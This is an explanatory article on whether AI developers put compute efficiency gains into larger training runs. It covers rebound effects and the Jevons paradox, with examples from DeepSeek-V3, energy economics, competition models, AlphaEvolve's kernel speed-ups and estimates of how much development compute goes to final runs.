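# Reinvestment of compute efficiency savings into larger AI training runs

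## What does it mean to reinvest a compute saving?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing. Reinvesting such a saving means using the freed computing, or the money it would have cost, to train a stronger model instead of cutting the budget. Whether developers do this affects how fast AI improves and how many chips and power stations the industry will need.

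### Training runs and what they cost

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the main stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a fragment of text) across a huge body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions that training requires, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

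DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Including two short later stages, training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the run at about 2.9×10^24 FLOP.

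Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that connects operations to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second under ideal conditions, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. An H800 peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so at full speed DeepSeek's run would have needed about 0.8 million chip-hours. It took 2.8 million, which implies a utilization just under 30% of the 16-bit peak. This is consistent with the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

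Frontier runs cost far more. The most expensive now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. That figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Anthropic's total compute costs, which include serving its users, were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

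*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts energy at 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a model. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A developer that has already bought its chips therefore saves very little money when a training run needs less compute. Instead, some of its chips are left idle, and it has to find another use for them.

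### How an efficiency gain shifts the curve

Larger training runs produce better models, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. In this example, each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points.

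A better training method moves the whole line to the left. The size of the move is the efficiency multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. A multiplier of 2 halves that compute. A developer that was about to spend $100 million can then train the same model for $50 million and save the rest, or still spend $100 million and get a model that would have cost $200 million under the old method.

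Effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency multiplier relative to a chosen baseline, measures the gain from the second option. Here it doubles. In Amodei's hypothetical figures, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks solved, so a doubling adds about six, and the model solves 66% of the tasks instead of 60%.

The two ends of this choice have names. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, introduced them for savings in data, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried them over to compute:

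- The **access effect**: a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. A company with only $50 million can now train what used to be a $100 million model.
- The **performance effect**: a given investment reaches higher performance. The company with $100 million gets the 66% model.

The same efficiency improvement produces an access effect for some actors and a performance effect for others. A developer reinvests when it chooses to take its own gain as performance. The access effect can be very large over a few years. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is more limited in this case because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a developer close to that ceiling has little reason to reinvest.

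The multiplier can also differ between small runs and large ones, in which case the line does not simply slide sideways. The research group Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. A multiplier measured in small test runs can therefore be a poor guide to what a developer gains by reinvesting in a large run.

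Some compute savings do little to help train stronger models. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a better one, reduces the compute needed to match existing performance and mostly widens access to that performance, according to a separate Epoch AI essay on DeepSeek and compute spending. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's main architectural changes, by contrast, to keep helping at larger scales.

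### Where savings come from

Turn the cost formula over, multiply by the efficiency multiplier, and it gives the effective compute that a dollar buys:

effective compute per dollar = (peak speed × utilization × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour) × efficiency multiplier

Better algorithms and data raise the multiplier. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion), so each token requires fewer operations. Better data helps because a model needs less text to learn from when that text is well filtered. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress.

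Faster code on the same chips raises utilization. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for results from other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work to let chips exchange most of these results while computing. The run needed the same number of operations but fewer chip-hours.

Better chips raise peak speed or lower the price of reaching it. The price performance of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues. Some gains fall into more than one of these categories. For example, DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which requires both a chip that supports the format and code that keeps rounding errors under control.

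For a developer with a budget in dollars, a twofold efficiency gain is worth the same whether it comes from chips, code or algorithms, and Amodei counts all of these as "compute multipliers". If the developer keeps its budget at $100 million, a twofold gain from chips or code doubles the number of operations it performs, while a twofold gain from algorithms leaves that number unchanged and doubles the value of each operation. Full reinvestment of an algorithmic gain therefore doesn't show up in FLOP counts, so it is safer to define reinvestment in terms of the budget.

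### Partial rebound, full rebound and the Jevons paradox

Economists call the share of an expected saving that disappears into greater use the rebound. In the running example the expected saving is $50 million. What the developer actually spends on its next run determines the rebound:

| Spending on the run | Rebound | Effective compute (old run = 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0% | 1.0 | Developer pockets the whole saving |
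| $70 million | 40% | 1.4 | Partial rebound |
| $100 million | 100% | 2.0 | Full rebound |
| $130 million | 160% | 2.6 | Jevons paradox, or "backfire" |

In general, with a rebound of R and a multiplier of m, effective compute grows by a factor of 1 + R(m − 1).

Under full rebound, the budget stays the same and the whole saving becomes additional effective compute. The Jevons paradox is the stronger claim that the efficiency gain causes the budget to rise. Much of the public argument conflates the two, which makes the case for expecting stronger models look weaker than it is. If efficiency doubled and rebound were 60%, the budget would fall, contrary to the paradox, but the developer would still have 1.6 times the effective compute.

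When budgets are growing anyway, it is hard to tell whether a developer spends more because of an efficiency improvement. Say the developer spent $100 million last year and had already planned a $300 million run for this year when the twofold improvement arrived. If it spends $300 million, its budget has tripled, but this is only full rebound because the improvement did not change its plan. The paradox requires it to spend more than $300 million. Testing for the paradox therefore requires more than last year's budget. It requires knowing what the developer would have spent this year without the improvement, which nobody observes.

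Amodei's essay makes both claims without distinguishing them. In one passage, he writes that efficiency gains cause companies to "spend more, not less" on training, which is the Jevons paradox. In another, he writes that companies put the gains into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", which is full rebound. He may well be right about both, but they need different evidence.

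### Coal in 1865

The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Britain's industry ran on coal, and many people hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make the supply last. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas". Missemer (2012) treats the book as the first foundation of the modern idea of rebound.

In Jevons's account, an ironworks learns to smelt a ton of iron with less coal. Profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises, even though each furnace uses less. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level while total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

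The case does not show that efficiency caused all of that growth. Jevons quotes a passage that attributes the increase only "in some part" to the new smelting process. He also excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his claim, because most of the coal a family saved would not be mined. He argued that where demand within one trade did not grow enough, other trades would use the saved coal, and chips are at least as easy to move between uses.

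Most later empirical studies of energy find some rebound, but not enough to raise total energy use, according to Epoch AI's essay on compute spending. The size of the rebound varies by market. Better fuel economy in cars tends to save fuel, while more efficient use of water has often raised consumption. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which we can't infer for AI from the example of coal.

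### DeepSeek in January 2025

The argument reached a wide public through DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and newspapers compared V3's $5.6 million cost with the $100 million that OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest loss ever for a US company, according to the broadcaster NBC DFW. Shares also fell well outside the chip industry. The power company Constellation lost a fifth of its value and Vistra, another power company, lost more than a quarter, according to *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025).

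The headline comparison was poor. DeepSeek states in its own report that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Amodei, citing press reports that he could not confirm, put the company's stock of chips at 50,000, worth about $1 billion. Comparing one training run with another is fairer, and the gap is still about elevenfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance, took 30.84 million chip-hours, against 2.788 million for V3.

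Amodei did not find this factor surprising. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best US models of a year earlier. A training cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been "on trend". Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but Epoch AI, using a slower rate of about threefold a year, also saw V3 as part of a long-running trend.

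Investors who sold that day were betting that cheaper training would mean fewer chips, fewer data centers and less electricity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, immediately disagreed. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win for tech* (Rogelberg, 2025), he wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket". Microsoft rents out computing power, so it stood to gain if he was right. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* explains that, by this reasoning, DeepSeek's progress would raise demand for data centers and Nvidia's chips, but it goes on to dispute the argument.

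Nadella's forecast was about people using AI, so it could come true even if no company ever trained a larger model. Amodei predicted that US and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's methods to multi-billion-dollar training runs, get better models than they had planned, and keep raising their budgets. He called the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling". In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim similarly argued that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use the same discoveries to train more powerful models.

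Epoch AI traced the disagreement to how valuable better models would be. If AI had nearly reached its limits with the chatbots of early 2025, the market would eventually saturate, as it did for mobile phones, because a second phone adds little. Further savings would then mostly reduce spending. If larger models could take over much of the work that people do, developers would have reason to put the whole saving into the next run and to seek more funding as well.

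## When does cheaper training lead a developer to buy more of it?

When a developer learns to train the same model with half the compute, the price it pays for effective compute falls by half. How much more it buys at the new price depends on its price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 were in effect betting that this elasticity was low.

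### From elasticity to rebound

Let A be the efficiency multiplier, p the price of a unit of physical compute and e the elasticity. Each unit of compute now does the work of A old units, so a unit of effective compute costs p/A. With a constant elasticity, the developer buys effective compute in proportion to (p/A)^(−e). If p stays the same, that quantity grows by a factor of A^e. Each unit of it takes only 1/A as much physical compute as before, so physical compute changes by a factor of

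A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

Spending on compute changes by the same factor. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency, so that A = 2:

- If e = 0.5, the factor is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. The developer uses 29% less compute, and its effective compute still rises by 41%.
- If e = 1, the factor is 1. The developer uses as much compute as before, and its effective compute doubles.
- If e = 1.5, the factor is 2^0.5, or 1.41. The developer uses 41% more compute, and its effective compute grows 2.8-fold.

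An elasticity of 1 is therefore the dividing line between partial rebound and the Jevons paradox. For small improvements, the rebound equals the elasticity. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020), a survey of energy research, defines rebound as one plus the percentage change in energy use for each 1% gain in efficiency. The formula above puts that change at e − 1, so the rebound is e. For large improvements, the rebound differs slightly from e. If e = 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency gives a rebound of 41%, not 50%.

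In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) knew of no estimate of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of AI training. The nearest figures they found come from cloud computing, where companies rent machines by the hour. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. More recent work gives averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and another study gives about 0.5. These estimates fall on both sides of 1 and describe customers renting general-purpose machines, who have little in common with a company deciding how large a model to train. For that company, it is more useful to start from what a better model would earn.

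### What a stronger model is worth

Let V(x) be the money a developer expects to earn from a model trained with x units of effective compute. If it buys C units of physical compute, its profit is V(AC) − pC. It should keep buying until one more unit of effective compute earns only what it costs:

V′(AC) = p/A

When A doubles, the right-hand side halves, so the developer should expand until the value of an extra unit has also halved. How much it expands depends on the shape of V.

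If value is logarithmic, V = v ln(AC), every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of money. The condition then reduces to pC = v, which does not depend on A, so the best budget is the same before and after the improvement.

Amodei's hypothetical curve, on which a model gains 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost, shows why. If each point earns the developer $11.5 million, its best budget is $100 million, because at that level a further 1% costs $1 million and adds 0.086 points, which earn about $1 million. After efficiency doubles, the model is six points better at any budget. But a further 1% still costs $1 million and adds 0.086 points, so the developer has no reason to change its budget. A developer can therefore choose to keep its budget flat after an efficiency gain, in which case the whole gain goes into improving the model.

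If value instead follows a power law, V = v(AC)^b with b between 0 and 1, each doubling of effective compute adds more money than the last. Solving the same condition gives

C ∝ A^(b/(1 − b))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent is positive, so the budget always rises. With b = 1/2, a doubling of efficiency doubles the budget and quadruples effective compute. As b approaches 1 the response explodes, and at b = 1 or above the developer has no best budget at all: if the investment pays, it should spend every dollar it can raise.

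The value of a better model can also level off. If a model already does everything its customers want, a doubling of efficiency lets the developer halve its training budget and lose nothing. If value approaches its maximum gradually, the developer uses part of the gain to train a better model and saves the rest. The table compares these cases for a doubling of efficiency.

| How value grows with effective compute | Elasticity | Change in compute budget | Effective compute (old = 1) | Rebound |
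|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because value has reached its ceiling | 0 | −50% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Each doubling halves the gap to the ceiling | 0.5 | −29% | 1.4 | 41% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | none | 2.0 | 100% |
| Power law, b = 1/3 | 1.5 | +41% | 2.8 | 183% |
| Power law, b = 1/2 | 2 | +100% | 4.0 | 300% |

Even for a valuable model, the Jevons paradox thus requires the value of further compute to fall more slowly than it would on a logarithmic curve.

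There is some reason to think it does, up to a point. An Epoch AI essay on training and running models observes that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. A better-trained model needs less computing to do a given job, and a weaker one can often match it by trying many answers or reasoning for longer. On Epoch AI's rough estimate, using ten times more training compute cuts the running compute needed for a job by about a factor of ten. Total output is then proportional to running compute times training compute, so doubling the training compute doubles what a given stock of chips can produce. If the price of that output held steady, b would be about 1.

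The price would probably fall as output grows. If buyers of AI output have an elasticity of 2, revenue rises only with the square root of output, and b drops to 1/2. If their elasticity is 1 or less, extra output brings in no extra revenue. Epoch AI also finds that the trade-off usually works across only a few orders of magnitude, and that for any particular task, more training eventually brings no meaningful improvement. A developer could therefore raise its budget after every efficiency gain for years and later begin to cut it.

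### Chips the developer already has

All of this assumes the developer can choose how much compute to pay for. In the short run it often can't, because it has already bought or leased its chips and pays for them whether or not it uses them.

A developer that already has its chips can save only the cost of running them. If a better training method frees half of the chips in a one-gigawatt data center, switching those off saves at most about $0.45 billion a year, half of the operating cost that Epoch AI gives. Almost any use of the chips is worth more than that. So the developer keeps all of them running, its physical compute stays the same, and its effective compute grows by the full factor of A.

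This makes the short-run rebound 100% almost regardless of the elasticity. A developer with an elasticity of 0.5 would have rented 29% fewer chips if it paid by the hour, but it uses every chip it owns. The rebound also cannot exceed 100% until new chips arrive. The elasticity matters again when the developer places its next order.

One exception is a developer that can rent out its spare chips. Each hour of training then costs it the rent it gives up, so it faces the market price again. The developer can also use its chips for experiments or for serving customers instead of training the next model.

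### Developers that would spend more if they could

Amodei makes the stronger claim that companies put the whole of each efficiency gain into smarter models, and that only a lack of money holds them back. He argues that companies want smarter models and use efficiency gains to reach them faster. In his view, people expect AI to get cheaper the way other products do because they picture it as a single thing of constant quality.

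In terms of the model above, Amodei is describing a company whose best budget is larger than it can raise. Suppose it would like to spend $1 billion on a training run but can raise only $300 million. If efficiency doubles, the company may want a larger budget, but it will still spend $300 million and its effective compute will double, so the rebound is exactly 100%. A hard limit on the number of chips a company can buy, such as an export control, has the same effect.

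The budget itself rises only if the improvement leads someone to provide more money. Epoch AI suggests this could happen if better algorithms help developers reach breakthroughs that win them further funding. That is plausible, but it makes the Jevons paradox depend on investors as well as developers. It also explains how Amodei could write both that companies spend more and that they spend what they had already planned. A company short of money spends its planned budget at first and can spend more only after its next funding round.

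Amodei has seen these decisions from the inside, and he says every frontier developer regularly finds efficiency improvements of 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. But his essay gives no budgets from before and after any of them. He also had an interest in the conclusion, because he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that argument would be much weaker if efficient training made large numbers of chips unnecessary. And Anthropic has to raise money for ever larger runs, which investors are more likely to provide if they believe compute will stay valuable.

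### Does AI replace other spending?

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in early 2025 without relying on developers' statements about themselves. It asked whether AI is a gross substitute for the other things people buy or a gross complement to them, rather than using the coal analogy.

When a product gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if it is a gross substitute for other goods, because it draws spending away from them, and falls if it is a gross complement, because people need it alongside them. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. For a product that makes up a small share of total spending, this elasticity is close to the ordinary price elasticity, so Epoch AI was applying the same test as the rebound formula, but to the whole economy.

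The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com boom ended, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI interprets this history as computing being a gross substitute for decades, then becoming a gross complement once most people had the machines they wanted.

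Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern because AI can do people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and about 0.6% to computing hardware. If AI could replace workers in every job, employers would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, about 100 times current spending on computing hardware. Before then, Epoch AI expects spending to rise because better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding and cheaper AI services take over tasks from people.

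The argument holds if its forecast of what AI will be able to do is correct. Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency gains therefore need not reduce total spending. This doesn't establish that the gains caused the rise, because spending might have grown as fast, or faster, without them.

### What energy economists have measured

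Energy is the one field where economists have spent decades measuring rebounds. In an early survey, *Energy efficiency and consumption*, Greening, Greene and Difiglio (2000) described the rebound as a partial offset to the gains from efficiency and warned that researchers define it differently. Much of the disagreement since then comes from whether researchers measure the direct or the economy-wide rebound. The direct rebound counts only the extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as driving more in an efficient car. The economy-wide rebound adds all other effects, including the fuel burned on a flight that the driver buys with the money saved.

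Direct rebounds are modest. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), which drew on more than 500 studies and reports, estimated them at below 30% for home heating, home cooling and driving in rich countries, and perhaps near 10% for driving. Economy-wide estimates are higher and less certain. Sorrell concluded that they may often exceed 50%, but found no sign that efficiency routinely raises total energy use. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 later estimates, most of which were 50% or more. Two of these used long historical records, with Saunders estimating above 60% for Sweden and Bruns and colleagues about 100% for the United States. Stern also reports recent estimates near 100% but wants more research before trusting them. The evidence has moved toward larger rebounds since interest in Jevons's idea revived, but it still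 does not establish that the paradox is common.

The spread in these estimates is more useful for thinking about AI than the average. In the review by Brockway and colleagues, one model gives a rebound of 131% for electricity when Scottish producers become 5% more efficient. A similar model for the United Kingdom as a whole gives 27%. Most of the difference comes from exports, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales and can sell much more when its costs fall. A developer selling to customers all over the world looks more like Scotland than like the United Kingdom as a whole.

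A formula from the economist Harry Saunders, which Stern reproduces, points the same way. In the short run,

rebound = σ ÷ (1 − S)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs and S is energy's share of costs. With σ = 0.7 and S = 0.1, figures that Stern uses as an example, the short-run rebound is 78%. Now put compute in the place of energy, and suppose that it makes up half of a developer's costs. With the same σ, the rebound is 140%. A larger cost share matters because a saving on compute then makes the whole business cheaper, which encourages it to expand. The formula does assume that the business can sell its extra output at an unchanged price, and this is the weak point when rival developers are all expanding at once.

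Sorrell also writes that efficiency is most likely to raise total energy use when a technology has many uses, is adopted more by producers than by consumers, and is still at an early stage. Steam engines and electric motors are the historical examples, and home insulation is the opposite case. AI training is close to the steam engine in all three respects.

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, distinguish efficiency gains that cost nothing from policies that force people to buy efficient equipment. A costly mandate leaves people with less to spend, and in some models it saves even more energy than intended. A better training algorithm costs money to discover but little to use, so models that treat efficiency as free, including most of those Brockway and colleagues reviewed, are the closer match for AI training.

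Energy is a poor guide to whether demand for compute will level off, however. A household that heats its rooms to 20 degrees doesn't want them at 40, and Sorrell expects direct rebounds to shrink as demand for heating and driving levels off. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models have no such saturation point, because they keep improving as they get more compute, both in training and when they answer questions. They expect developers to reinvest the gain even if software became a thousand times as efficient. But the size of the rebound also depends on whether customers will keep paying for each improvement, which their argument doesn't settle.

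Wiesner and colleagues contrast this with ordinary data centers between 2010 and 2018, when computing grew by 550% and electricity use by only about 6%. They present those years as a time when efficiency kept energy use under control. But data centers became about six times as efficient and did about six and a half times as much computing. Taken at face value, that is a rebound of about 107%, meaning the growth in computing slightly more than offset the efficiency savings. Nobody knows how much of that growth would have happened anyway, as people took up smartphones and streaming video, but nearly flat electricity use is not evidence that data centers kept the savings instead of using them for more computing.

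### Does competition force developers to reinvest?

Competition may force a developer to reinvest savings it would rather keep. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal economic model in which a few companies train AI models and customers choose among them by comparing them. In this model, when one company improves its AI model, the others lose value even though they work as well as before. Even the market leader has to keep investing to hold its position, which Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect.

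In a simple example, two competing developers divide a $400 million market in proportion to their effective compute. Each spends $100 million on training and earns $200 million, for a profit of $100 million. Neither can increase its profit by spending more or less. Then both learn to train twice as efficiently.

If one developer cuts its budget to $50 million while the other keeps spending $100 million, the one that cuts saves $50 million on training, but its market share falls to a third and it loses $67 million in revenue. If both cut their budgets to $50 million, they still split the market evenly, and each makes a profit of $150 million. But either one could then earn more by raising its budget, so without an agreement both go back to spending $100 million. They end up with better models and the same profits as before.

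Competition therefore forces reinvestment in this example, with a rebound of exactly 100%, but it does not produce the Jevons paradox. Both developers became more efficient by the same factor, so neither gained an advantage, and the market they compete for is still worth $400 million. Budgets would rise only if better models made the market bigger, which again depends on what a stronger model is worth.

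If only one developer has the new method, its rebound is 78%, slightly lower than when both have it. Both developers then spend about $89 million, and the more efficient one takes two-thirds of the market. It no longer needs its full budget to stay ahead, and its rival gains less by trying to catch up.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that customers leave a model that has fallen behind. Zhang and Zhang's simulation cannot test this assumption because it contains the same mechanisms as their equations. Some customers may stay, since Amodei says that models have different strengths and that many people use Claude because they like how it interacts with them. Loyal customers would shrink the part of the market that developers compete for, and both budgets with it, but they would not stop the developers from reinvesting a shared gain to compete for the rest.

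Developers can also compete by cutting prices or building AI into search engines and office software, rather than by training the strongest model. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that where companies profit most from wider use, they put efficiency gains into expanding it, and that they could train large models less often while their total use of computing kept growing. This competition would still keep a developer from keeping its savings as profit, but the freed chips would go to serving users.

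## Where do the freed chips go?

A developer that keeps its chips busy after an efficiency gain can use the freed chips for a larger training run or for other work. The gain often frees fewer chips than the headline figure suggests, because most improvements speed up only one part of a training run, and final training runs use only part of a developer's computing.

### How a 23% speed-up saved 1%

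In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* introduced a system that searches for better algorithms by trial and error. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each version. The programs go into a database, which supplies the starting points for the next round.

Google tried AlphaEvolve on a kernel it uses to train Gemini itself. A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. This kernel splits each multiplication into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to split it. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

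Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, explains the gap between these two numbers. If one part of a job takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

The rest of the job takes as long as before. Google did not publish f for its kernel, but we can infer it from the formula. If "23% faster" means the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, each multiplication takes 18.7% less time, and f is 1% ÷ 18.7%, or 5.3%. If it means each multiplication takes 23% less time, f is 1% ÷ 23%, or 4.3%. The kernel therefore took roughly 4% to 5% of training time. Google presumably rounded the 1%, so the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

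By the same law, Gemini's training would be only 4% to 5% shorter even if the kernel took no time. The saving from any speed-up depends on how much of the training time it applies to. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for one of the main operations in a transformer, by up to 32.5%, but Google gave no figure for the effect on a whole training run. If that kernel took 10% of a run, a 32.5% speed-up would shorten the run by about 2.5%.

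A 1% cut in training time multiplies efficiency by 1.01. Amodei describes gains of 1.2 times as routine at frontier companies. Matching one of those gains would take 18 improvements the size of Google's, and doubling efficiency would take 69.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, found Google's efficiency gains impressive. He said he could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had published too little about them.

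### A smaller percentage of a much larger total

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year.

This is a smaller percentage than 1%, but it applies to everything Google runs, including its search engine and video service. The faster kernel would free as much computing only if training Gemini took up 70% of Google's total.

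Google says the scheduling gain lets it complete more tasks with the same resources. It therefore reinvests all of the recovered capacity, but in whatever jobs are waiting, and it does not say how much of that capacity is AI chips. Google describes the time saved in training Gemini only as "considerable savings" and does not say whether the next Gemini run was larger, finished earlier or cost less.

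A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave no newer figure for Gemini's training time. Google now regularly uses the system to design its own AI chips and reports a 20% reduction in the extra data its Spanner database writes to storage. The largest training gains in the update come from customers. The chemistry software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and to run. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality.

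If Klarna's gain came from faster code, Amdahl's law implies that this code took at least half of the training time. Google's engineers had probably already removed most inefficiencies of that size from Gemini. The same tool can therefore produce a multiplier of 2 at one company and 1.01 at another, and the companies that train the largest models are likely nearer the low end.

### Final runs are a small part of development compute

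In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with the cost of all development compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had just listed their shares in Hong Kong, which required them to publish their compute spending.

Denain and Wu took a year of development spending from each company's listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that the company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for most of the work before a release. They converted FLOP to dollars with the cost formula given earlier. The companies do not publish their utilization or price per chip-hour, so Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. For OpenAI, they used an existing Epoch AI estimate.

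The table applies a 1% saving, like Google's, to each company. One column shows the result if the saving helps only final runs, and the other shows the result if it helps all development work equally.

| Developer | Development compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Saving if only final runs benefit | Saving if all development benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.8 million (0.10%) | $50 million (1%) |
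| MiniMax, Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $0.3 million (0.23%) | $1.4 million (1%) |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $0.3 million (0.12%) | $2.2 million (1%) |

At OpenAI, a 1% saving confined to final runs would have freed only about a thousandth of development compute. The real figure would probably be higher, because many experiments train smaller versions of the same model with the same code. But it would still be less than 1%, because some development compute goes to generating synthetic data, which mostly means running a model rather than training one. Chips used for experiments also sit idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next, and a faster kernel wouldn't reduce that idle time.

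These shares are rough. Epoch AI based the OpenAI estimate on press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%. The reports drew on documents from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

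The cost of the largest run in the estimate, GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Even at $1.2 billion, which is unlikely, GPT-4.5 would have used only about a quarter of OpenAI's development compute.

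MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is a lower bound, because MiniMax's total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's total appears to leave out computing on hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the actual arithmetic, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

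All three companies spent most of their budgets on something other than final runs. A company behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because it can copy what works and skip the failed experiments. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

Because of this split, a developer that wants a much larger final run may gain more from cheaper experiments than from cheaper training of the final model. If OpenAI had made everything except its final runs 10% cheaper in 2024, it would have freed about $450 million, almost enough to double its spending on final runs. Making the final runs 10% cheaper would have freed only $48 million, enough to expand the other work by about 1%.

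### What else a developer can do with the chips

AI chips can switch between large and small jobs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs one site could complete in a month. A developer could use the same site for many small experiments or for a single run far larger than GPT-4's. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

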